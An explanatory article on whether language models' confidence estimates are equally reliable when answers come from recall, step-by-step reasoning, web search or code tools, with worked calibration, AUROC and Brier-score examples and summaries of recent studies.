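# Whether the reliability of an AI's confidence depends on how it reached its answer

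## What makes an AI's confidence reliable, and by what methods does it reach answers?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to read much like its right ones. People who build on these models therefore often also ask for a confidence, a figure for how likely the answer is to be correct. Meteorologists asked whether to believe such figures in weather forecasts long before language models existed, and some of the measures below come from them.

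A model asked on what day of the week Apollo 11 landed on the Moon could reach the correct answer, Sunday, in at least four ways. It could answer directly from what it learned in training. It could start from the date, 20 July 1969, and count through years and leap years to work out the weekday. Search software could fetch a page about the mission, and the model could copy the day from it. Or the model could write a line of code that passes the date to a calendar function. Suppose the reply ends with "90% sure" in each case.

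Each method can fail in a different way. A model counting days can mishandle a leap year. A web page may give the weekday of the launch, a Wednesday, instead of the event in question. The calendar function makes no arithmetic mistakes, but if the model enters the wrong date, it will return the weekday for that date. An answer from memory leaves nothing to inspect. In principle, a model could account for these differences, so that 90% confidence was equally reliable whichever method it used. It could also say "90%" with little regard for how likely the answer is to be right. Whether the four confidence figures deserve equal trust depends on which of these the model does.

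### The four methods

Recall means answering from what the model learned in training, without written reasoning or an outside source. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, use TruthfulQA, a recall question set whose wrong options are common misconceptions. They pair it with SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer.

In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A user can get a model to do this just by asking, and developers can train a model to do it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as language models that learned multi-step reasoning through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. A model's thinking budget is how much of this reasoning it may do or has to do.

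Retrieval and tool use both bring in outside material. With retrieval, a surrounding system finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers, whereas with tool use, the model decides to call an outside program and then reads the result. Which program it calls matters a good deal. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence tools, such as web search, which return information that may be wrong or irrelevant, from verification tools, such as code interpreters, calculators, database queries and symbolic solvers, which run something and return a definite result or an error. A definite result can still be the wrong answer, for example when the model looks up the weekday of 20 July 1968 but the question is about another date.

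Real systems combine these methods. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude decides when to search, can search several times within one request, and in newer versions can write and run code to filter the results before reading them. This code doesn't verify the answer, so an overseer can't conclude that an answer was checked just because the system has a code interpreter. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for its GPT-5.6 models lists six settings for reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and describes a feature that lets the model write a program to call other tools and process what they return. A reader can therefore learn very little from a model's name about how it reached a particular answer.

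Claude searches for things like recent news and current prices, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. Because the two methods are used on different kinds of questions, a raw comparison between them can mislead.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model gives in words or numbers. The prompt asks for it along with the answer. It takes only a few extra tokens and can be read from the reply, so it works even with a model whose owner reveals nothing of its internals. It is also the kind of confidence that matters most to users, because people and downstream programs see only the generated text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. But the model produces a figure such as "90%" by the same next-token process as the answer, and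 nothing in that process forces the figure to match how often the model is right.

Token-probability confidence comes from inside that process. Before writing each token the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of that exact wording:

p(answer | text before it) = p(token 1 | text before it) × p(token 2 | text before it, token 1) × …

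If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Researchers use both the product and the geometric mean, which for two tokens is the square root of the product, here about 0.85. They often choose the geometric mean because long answers get low products merely for being long.

The formula measures the probability of a particular wording, not of its meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model can be quite sure of the meaning and still spread its probability over these phrasings. Each factor in the formula also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) explains that the same answer gets one token score after a bare question and another after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. Reasoning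 written before the answer affects the score too. If it has just concluded that the day was a Sunday, "Sunday" is a very likely next token, whether or not the reasoning was any good.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can see these probabilities, but the companies behind closed reasoning models generally withhold them, as Mei and colleagues note. In mid-2025 Microsoft listed token log-probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its Azure cloud service. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message showing the same restriction. Outsiders therefore cannot use this kind of confidence for many of the systems in everyday use.

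Agreement confidence relies on models normally choosing tokens with some randomness, so that repeated runs can give different answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) defines it as the share of K samples that match the most common answer. If eight of ten runs answer "Sunday", the confidence is 0.8. Like stated confidence, it needs only the model's text, but it takes K times the computation, and for a reasoning model every extra sample is another full chain of thought. It is also coarse, since two samples can only give 0.5 or 1. Someone also has to decide when two answers count as the same, which is easy for weekdays but much harder for paragraphs.

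Agreement between runs measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. A model can repeat a misconception from its training in ten runs out of ten. If a retrieval system gives the model the same wrong page on every run, the runs will probably agree for that reason alone.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, divide confidence into what one asks the model for and what one infers. They also describe a hybrid, in which one asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to "true". Alves and Vermeersch train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, which requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The three kinds above are enough for most purposes, but they can give different values for the same answer.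 The answer "Sunday" might have a stated confidence of 90%, a token probability of 72% and an agreement of 80%. If a comparison between recall and web search uses stated confidence for one and agreement for the other, it changes both the method of answering and the measure of confidence.

### Calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p that the model uses. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, and measuring it requires knowing which of them are right. If a model says with 90% confidence that Apollo 11 landed on a Sunday, that answer alone is neither well nor badly calibrated.

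Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 45 of those are right, or 75%. It gives 60% to the other 40, and 22 of those are right, or 55%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 5 points. The usual summary, the expected calibration error or ECE, averages the gaps and weights each by the size of its group:

(60/100) × 15 + (40/100) × 5 = 9 + 2 = 11 points

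Both gaps here are cases of overconfidence, meaning that confidence is higher than accuracy. The ECE alone would not show this, because it ignores the sign of each gap. A model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also have an ECE of 11.

Because confidence values are scattered (87%, 93% and so on), researchers usually sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. This can hide errors. For example, a bin might hold 50 answers at 92% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 98%, of which 40 are right. The bin's average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%, a gap of 5 points, but the two groups have separate gaps of 8 and 18 points, which average 13. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can also change which confidence measure performs best.

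Errors in confidence can cancel between methods in the same way. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers it recalled and 50 it computed with code, and 40 of the recalled answers and all 50 of the computed ones are right. Overall, 90 of the 100 answers are right, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, even though it was overconfident in the recalled answers, of which 80% were right, and underconfident in the computed ones. Testing whether confidence means the same thing across methods therefore requires measuring calibration separately for each method.

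### Discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the 100-answer example, 67 answers are right, so a model that gave every answer 67% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not help identify the 33 wrong answers.

That model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states that ties get half credit, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance. A model scores 1 if all its right answers have higher confidence than all its wrong ones.

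For the model that used 90% and 60%, pairing each of the 67 right answers with each of the 33 wrong ones gives 2,211 pairs. The right answer has 90% and the wrong one 60% in 45 × 18 = 810 pairs, and the two tie in another 1,071. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (810 + 535.5) / 2,211, or about 0.61, which is slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be overconfident. If it gave 99% to each of the 67 right answers and 95% to each of the 33 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be 32 points because of the high confidence in the wrong answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

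This is the easier of the two faults to correct. Anyone who has enough past answers with known outcomes can fit a recalibration map, a correction that turns raw confidence into a more accurate probability. Here the map would change 99% to 100% and 95% to 0%. No such map can fix the model that gives 67% to everything. More generally, Alves and Vermeersch point out that a correction that preserves the ranking cannot add discrimination that the ranking lacks.

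The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. For the 100 answers:

(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.226

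| Confidence given to the same 100 answers (67 right) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60 answers (45 right), 60% to 40 (22 right) | 11 points | 0.61 | 0.226 |
| 67% to every answer | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.221 |
| 99% to every right answer, 95% to every wrong one | 32 points | 1.00 | 0.298 |

Assigning a flat 67% to every answer gives a better Brier score than the model's mix of 90% and 60%. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy (1973) shows why. It splits the Brier score into a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating better answers from worse, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the 90%-and-60% model, that comes to 0.0145 − 0.0096 + 0.2211. The model's 90% answers were right 75% of the time and its 60% answers 55% of the time, so it separated them a little, but its overconfidence worsened the score by more than the separation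 improved it. The last term complicates comparisons between methods, since a method that gets more answers right can have a better Brier score without its confidence being any more informative.

### What an overseer does with the number

An overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept, check or reject an answer. Checking can mean passing the answer to a human reviewer or looking the matter up, while rejecting means dropping it without spending effort on it. Alves and Vermeersch describe the usual arrangement as a gate, in which answers above a threshold go through and the rest go to a person. Without a gate, the overseer must either accept every answer, including the wrong ones, or have a reviewer read them all. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the choice between accepting and escalating as selective prediction, which trades the share of answers accepted against the errors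 among them.

Both properties matter for the gate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a check always catches an error but means a loss of 1 unit, while accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 8. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right loses 8 × (1 − p) units on average, which is less than 1 when p is above 87.5%. An overseer who takes the model's 90% at face value will therefore accept those 60 answers, expecting to lose 48 units instead of the 60 lost by checking them. But 15 of the answers are wrong, so the overseer loses 120. With the flat 67%, the overseer loses nothing to false confidence but has to check all 100 answers, so asking for a confidence didn't help.

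The harm an error does also varies from one action to the next. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. The two actions could have the same chance of failure and still call for quite different confidence thresholds. Whether the threshold should also change with the method depends on how often each method's "90%" answers have been correct in practice.

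## How can the effect of the method be separated from the difficulty of the question?

An overseer with a log of past answers can check how often each method's answers were right when the model stated 90% confidence. Suppose the model answered easy questions directly and searched the web on hard ones, and that at 90% confidence its direct answers were right 85% of the time and its answers after a search only 60% of the time. The harder questions could explain the lower accuracy after a search, which would otherwise suggest that searching makes the model badly overconfident. If the model had answered the hard questions from memory, it might still have stated 90% and been right 35% of the time. In that case, search narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 55 points to 30.

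| | Stated confidence | Right when answered directly | Right after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 85% | not in the log |
| Hard questions | 90% | 35% (not in the log) | 60% |

Difficulty is what statisticians call a confounder. It affects both which method the model uses and how often the model is right, so the difference between the log's two figures reflects both the method and the difficulty of the questions.

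Ordinary use tends to produce this pattern because people switch on search or longer reasoning when they expect a question to be hard, and many systems do the same automatically. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) describes systems that use token probabilities, other signs of uncertainty or the complexity of the question to decide whether to search. One of the paper's baselines is a simple rule that fetches the most text for questions of 18 words or more, or for those with at least two markers such as "whose" and "before".

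The confounded figure of 60% is still useful to an overseer who only wants to know how far to trust the next search answer, as long as the model keeps searching on the same sort of question. The missing 35% matters to someone deciding whether to turn search on, or asking whether searching itself distorts the model's confidence. It also matters when the routing changes, because the 60% is out of date if the model starts to search on easy questions too.

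### How much difficulty can do by itself

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built a test in which only the difficulty varies. They gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probabilities come from American life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

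So the same models went from heavy overconfidence to underconfidence without any change of method. If a system had searched for the one-year questions and answered the 20-year ones from memory, it would have looked overconfident when searching and underconfident when recalling, even if neither method had any effect. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, arguing that confidence follows accuracy only loosely and so drops less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

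One could compare methods only among questions with similar difficulty ratings, but good ratings are hard to get. Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, and the reverse. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success. A more basic problem is that difficulty depends on the method, so a single rating can't describe a question for every method. For example, multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard from memory but trivial with a code interpreter, and an obscure date may be impossible to recall but easy to look up.

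### Asking the same questions by each method

The obvious remedy is to make the model answer every question both ways, which fills in the missing cells of the table. The result still depends on which questions are used. Suppose search makes no difference on the easy questions above. On the hard questions alone, search narrows the gap by 25 points. On an equal mix of easy and hard questions, direct answers are right 60% of the time and search answers 72.5%, so the gap narrows by only 12.5 points.

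Benchmarks can also bias the comparison in less visible ways. *Humanity's Last Exam*, made by Scale Labs and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, contains 2,500 expert-written questions. The organisers considered only questions that several leading models got wrong or, for multiple choice, answered no better than chance. They later looked for questions that a model with search answered correctly and a model without search got wrong, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. This makes sense for a test of expert knowledge, but a comparison of recall and search on the remaining questions would leave out many of those on which search helps most. Comparing search agents with code agents, as Xuan and colleagues do, is also difficult because few questions suit both tools.

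The model should also stay the same. One company's reasoning model and another's chat model differ in size, training data and much else besides the method. Many researchers therefore take one model and switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, or vary its thinking budget. Changing only a prompt or a setting leaves the underlying model unchanged. But "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions are sometimes trained separately from the same earlier model, so comparing them also includes the effect of that training.

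Even when thinking can be switched on and off in the same model, the comparison gives a result only for that model. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, on questions they could not answer from the video. With thinking on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised such questions more often, by 4 to 13 points depending on the dataset. In another pair of models, the thinking version did worse at this than the instruction-following version. Reducing the thinking budget of a third model hardly changed its calibration. The benefit seems to depend on how developers trained the reasoning, so one pair of models is poor evidence about reasoning in general.

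Researchers can control the comparison more strictly by not rerunning the model. Chhikara replays stored answers and evidence so that only the confidence score changes. This isolates how a system uses the score, but it cannot show how the model would have answered by another method.

### Why more accurate methods tend to look better calibrated

Methods differ in accuracy even on identical questions, and this alone changes the ECE. If a model states 90% for everything and is right less often than that, its ECE is 90% minus its accuracy. In the example, search raised accuracy on the hard questions from 35% to 60% and left every confidence at 90%. The ECE fell by 25 points only because more answers were correct; the model's confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

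This happens with real models. Mei and colleagues compared accuracy and ECE across five question sets for four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. The two were negatively correlated for every model, from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini. With only five question sets per model, the exact correlations mean little. But the explanation is convincing, because most of the stated confidences were between 85% and 100% regardless of the question set.

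Newer models show the same tendency, with large exceptions. In November 2026, the leaderboard that Scale Labs keeps for its exam listed a model with 2.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 89, and one with 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. The leaderboard squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. Yet two models with 46.5% and 46.4% accuracy had errors of 20 and 51. A model with 46.4% accuracy could get an error of 51 by stating about 97% confidence in every answer. Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be on average, since confidence can't exceed 100%, but overconfidence varies a lot between models below that limit.

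One way to remove the influence of accuracy is to look only at questions where it does not change. Mei and colleagues did this for two models at low, medium and high thinking budgets, using questions that the models got wrong at every budget. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE is just the average confidence. From the low to the high budget, it rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a higher budget had lowered the ECE because it raised accuracy. The two results are compatible because longer reasoning corrected some answers and made the model more confident in those it did not correct. However, this selection leaves out every question on which reasoning helped, and it can't show whether confidence in right answers also rose.

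Another way is to compare models with about equal accuracy. In the age-of-death test, the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues studied scored 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%, close to the best possible score of 56.8%. Their ECEs were 3.7 and 15.0 points, respectively. The reasoning models' overconfidence also grew less with difficulty, by about 1.7 points for each 10-point rise, compared with 7.3 for the chat models. Accuracy can't explain a difference that large. It is much less clear that the method explains it, because the prompt told the chat models to reason step by step too. The two groups also differed in training and often in size, so the cause could be the method, the training or the size.

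*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a study listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the most direct evidence from comparisons at equal accuracy. The researchers weakened models by reducing their size, degrading part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short, or storing their internal numbers at lower precision. They also had models answer from supplied evidence. Models with comparable accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, depending on where their ability to answer came from. Models with partial or outdated memory were substantially more overconfident than models that had no relevant knowledge or answered from evidence.

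If this result holds up, 90% confidence in an answer based on a half-remembered fact deserves less trust than 90% confidence in one based on a document, even when the two methods are right equally often overall. But the study's numbers are unavailable, and the published abstract omits the effect sizes, model names, question sets and how closely accuracy matched. A model with deliberately damaged memory may also behave differently from an intact model that never learned a fact well. The result is a good reason to test answers from recall and answers from evidence separately, but it is not enough to set a threshold.

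### Discrimination depends on the questions too

Because the ECE is sensitive to accuracy, Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC beside it. In the example, the model's constant 90% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 under both methods, which would show that search had not improved the model. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* proposes a framework for separating a model's ability to judge its answers from its ability to answer.

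However, a confidence score can have a high AUROC just by tracking how difficult each question is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions, with chances of success spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and drew ten answers to each. One of the confidence scores it tested equalled the chance of success on the question, so it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It still had an ECE of 1 point, and its AUROC was 0.83 because right answers came mostly from easy questions.

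A method can therefore get a good AUROC just by being tested on questions that vary widely in difficulty. If a system sent only the harder half of these simulated questions to search, the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on those questions, though it would still be perfectly calibrated. Comparing methods by AUROC requires using the same questions for each, just as comparing them by ECE does.

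### When different kinds of confidence give different verdicts

A comparison that holds the model and the questions fixed can still reach opposite conclusions depending on how it measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested each of four open vision-language models on each of four sets of questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The researchers measured confidence by token probability, by agreement among ten samples, and by self-report, which was the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether it was confident in its answer.

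| Kind of confidence | ECE improved with reasoning | ECE worsened with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Self-report | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Agreement | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The effect of reasoning on calibration was negative, mixed or positive, depending on the column. Changes in accuracy seem to explain much of the self-report result. In 13 of the 16 pairs, self-report calibration improved when reasoning raised accuracy and worsened when reasoning lowered it. The pattern was clearest on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need knowledge from outside the picture, where reasoning lowered accuracy and self-report calibration worsened in all four models. The reasoning prompts also made the model reason before it reported its confidence, so turning reasoning on changed both how the model answered and how it was asked for its confidence.

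Higher accuracy can't explain why reasoning improved the calibration of agreement, because on OK-VQA the majority answer became less accurate in every model and calibration still improved. For Google's small Gemma 3 model, accuracy fell from 39% to 37% while the ECE fell from 45 to 35 points. If agreement was above accuracy throughout, it must have dropped from about 84% to about 72%. This is probably because the model repeats the same short guess without reasoning, while its written reasoning varies between runs, so agreement reflects more of its uncertainty. On a set of cat and dog breeds, however, reasoning made one model's agreement better calibrated but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

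Welch and colleagues tested one explanation for token probability, which is that the reasoning makes the final answer predictable because it already states that answer. They took 3,900 OK-VQA cases in which the reasoning contained the answer, blanked out each mention, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers did not change. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, almost back to the 0.498 that the model had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. The test was less clear on mathematical questions, where removing random words did considerable damage by itself.

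Token probability is therefore a poor measure for comparing recall with reasoning. Michael and colleagues had the same difficulty in a comparison they had planned in advance.

The problem can arise without any reasoning. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token probability. They did this for five open models on four question sets, which gives 20 settings. The token probability averaged 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question, and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt.

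Changing the text alone affected how stated confidence compared with token-probability confidence. After the bare question, their ECEs differed by 30.4 points on average, and changing the text shifted that difference by 28.7 points. The AUROC difference was 0.145 and shifted by 0.189. On each measure, the kind of confidence that looked better switched in 8 of the 20 settings. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Telling the model to give a short answer, without asking for a confidence, produced much of the shift.

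Each method puts different text before the answer, so a researcher cannot change the method without changing the context. A difference in token probability between methods will therefore always include some effect of the context. Kim and Kang studied short answers without reasoning, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the context's effect in large reasoning models is unknown.

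Stated confidence avoids that problem, but wording affects it too. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative, the models' stated confidence in it rose by 11.4 points. A model that copies an answer from a web page may use a different form from the one it would have recalled, and that difference alone could shift its confidence. Strict grading can add a second error by marking a correct answer wrong because of its form. In the bare-question condition, requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the ECE difference between the two kinds of confidence by 18.1 points. A comparison between methods therefore needs a grading rule that accepts the same answer in whatever form each method produces.

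## How reliable is confidence in answers recalled from training?

A model that has only learned to predict text, called a base model, is often well calibrated when it answers directly from memory. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to make them more useful. After post-training, models are often overconfident. Researchers had seen signs of both patterns by 2023, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They have since tested models on many more open-ended questions, and can now partly explain why learning to predict text would make a model calibrated.

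### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models built at Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They began with multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. This avoids the problem that one answer can be worded many ways. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

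For open questions, the model judged whether an answer it had just given was true, and its confidence was measured as the probability it assigned to "True". This probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but it was much better calibrated with 20 examples.

They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it. For each training question from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, they drew 30 answers from the model and trained an extra output to match the share that were correct. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the target was 67%. On trivia questions held back from training, the predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

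The predictions transferred less well to other tasks. On arithmetic, a model trained only on trivia ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.19. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training cut the Brier score to 0.04. Without that extra training, the model's predictions separated easier sums from harder ones but didn't match how often it got them right. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave low predictions to everything, and its Brier score of 0.43 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

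OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training made GPT-4's confidence less reliable on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, but the post-trained model's probabilities matched much less well.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage in models trained on human preferences. They largely repaired it by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities as it increases, to 2.5. On a question with two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The same temperature worked on three different question sets. Preference training therefore seems to have exaggerated these models' probabilities without destroying the information in them, though the researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that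 adjusting the temperature could not fix.

### Agreement between answers with the same meaning

A letter on a multiple-choice test is a single token, but most answers people want from a model are longer. The Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence in the meaning of an answer. To measure agreement confidence, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question and grouped those that meant the same thing.

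Suppose 35 of 50 answers to the Apollo 11 question mean Sunday, whether the model wrote "Sunday" or "It was a Sunday", while 10 mean Monday and 5 mean Saturday. The model's answer counts as Sunday, with 70% confidence.

To group the answers by meaning, the researchers used a second language model to extract a short answer from each full-sentence one. On trivia, they also used it to match equivalent short answers, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one. They sampled answers at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability the answering model gives it. The share of answers in a group therefore estimates the total probability of every wording with that meaning.

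Ordinary text-prediction training does not explicitly teach a model to judge meanings or report its confidence, so the model could plausibly give sensible probabilities to single tokens but not to whole ideas.

### Why predicting text could produce calibration

During training, a base model receives a penalty, called the loss, for each piece of text it predicts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text, so it shrinks as that probability rises.

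Suppose there are many questions on which a model's top answer has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by lowering every wording of its top answer until they total 60%, and raising everything else in proportion. The part of the average loss that depends on this split would fall:

before: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

after: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

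Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if its loss on them cannot be reduced by any adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of its top answer according to how confident it is in that answer. They also prove an approximate version, in which such adjustments can reduce a nearly calibrated model's loss only slightly. Both results hold for any way of grouping the answers.

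Training a large model rarely finds the best possible solution, but the researchers next assume that it finds all the easy improvements, so the model has already learned any simple change that would lower the loss. They cite a theorem that supports a weaker version of this claim, but nobody has proved it for real language models. The assumption is plausible because it requires little. A model can meet it and still be wrong about a great many facts.

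The assumption only helps if correcting overconfidence is easy for the model, which is not obvious, because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose it opens 40% of its answers with "Sunday" and 60% with "It", and half of those that open with "It" go on to say Sunday. The total for Sunday is 70%. To bring that down to 60%, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. The rule for each possible next token is:

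new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + k × g)

Here g is the chance that the answer will end up meaning Sunday if the model writes that token next, and k is the factor by which the model scales down all Sunday answers, about 0.64. The chance of opening with "Sunday" falls from 40% to 34%, and the chance of opening with "It" rises to 66%. After "It", the chance of going on to say Sunday falls from 50% to 39%. The total chance of a Sunday answer is now 60%.

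To apply this rule, the model must predict, before it writes anything, that it would say Sunday 70% of the time on this question. It must also predict where each opening is likely to lead. It does not need to identify the correct day. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has these predictions about its own answers, the adjustment takes only a small extra calculation. It remains a conjecture that training would find this adjustment.

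The argument also requires the questions to resemble the model's training text. The researchers would not expect it to hold for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which a model may repeat with high confidence because people often write them.

### What the experiments found

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, because such training no longer minimises the loss described above. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step through a hard problem, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

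Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. They gave two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems to models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered either in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. For the mathematics problems, they also answered with step-by-step reasoning.

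Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, who measured the probabilities of lettered options, the researchers found no link here between a base model's accuracy and its calibration. A small model can be calibrated on questions it mostly gets wrong if its answers vary enough. If its most common answer appears in only 5 of 50 samples, the model has 10% confidence in that answer, and it is calibrated if such answers are wrong nine times out of ten.

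Good calibration therefore doesn't stop a model from making things up. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated text predictor must give some probability to false facts. Someone who sees one answer without a confidence estimate can't tell whether the model would give the same answer in 49 other samples.

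Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison used three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model, and the second had also learned from example answers, using the same kind of loss as text prediction. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred over ones they rejected. The first two versions were fairly well calibrated and the third was not. This fits the theory, because only the third had trained on a different kind of objective, but the comparison covers a single family of models. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, for the 2026 ICLR conference, Nakkiran and colleagues say more broadly that instruction-tuning breaks calibration, although training on example answers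 did little harm in the Mistral comparison.

Reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on mathematics problems, even though they were calibrated when they answered the same problems at once. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is correct. When this happens on most problems, the most common answer is nearly always right while confidence stays well below 100%.

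For these base models, 60% agreement meant about a 60% chance of being right after a direct answer, but could mean a much higher chance after reasoning. An overseer who treated the two alike would send many correct answers for checking. Post-trained models that reasoned were less predictable, because they were underconfident on school-level problems and overconfident on harder ones.

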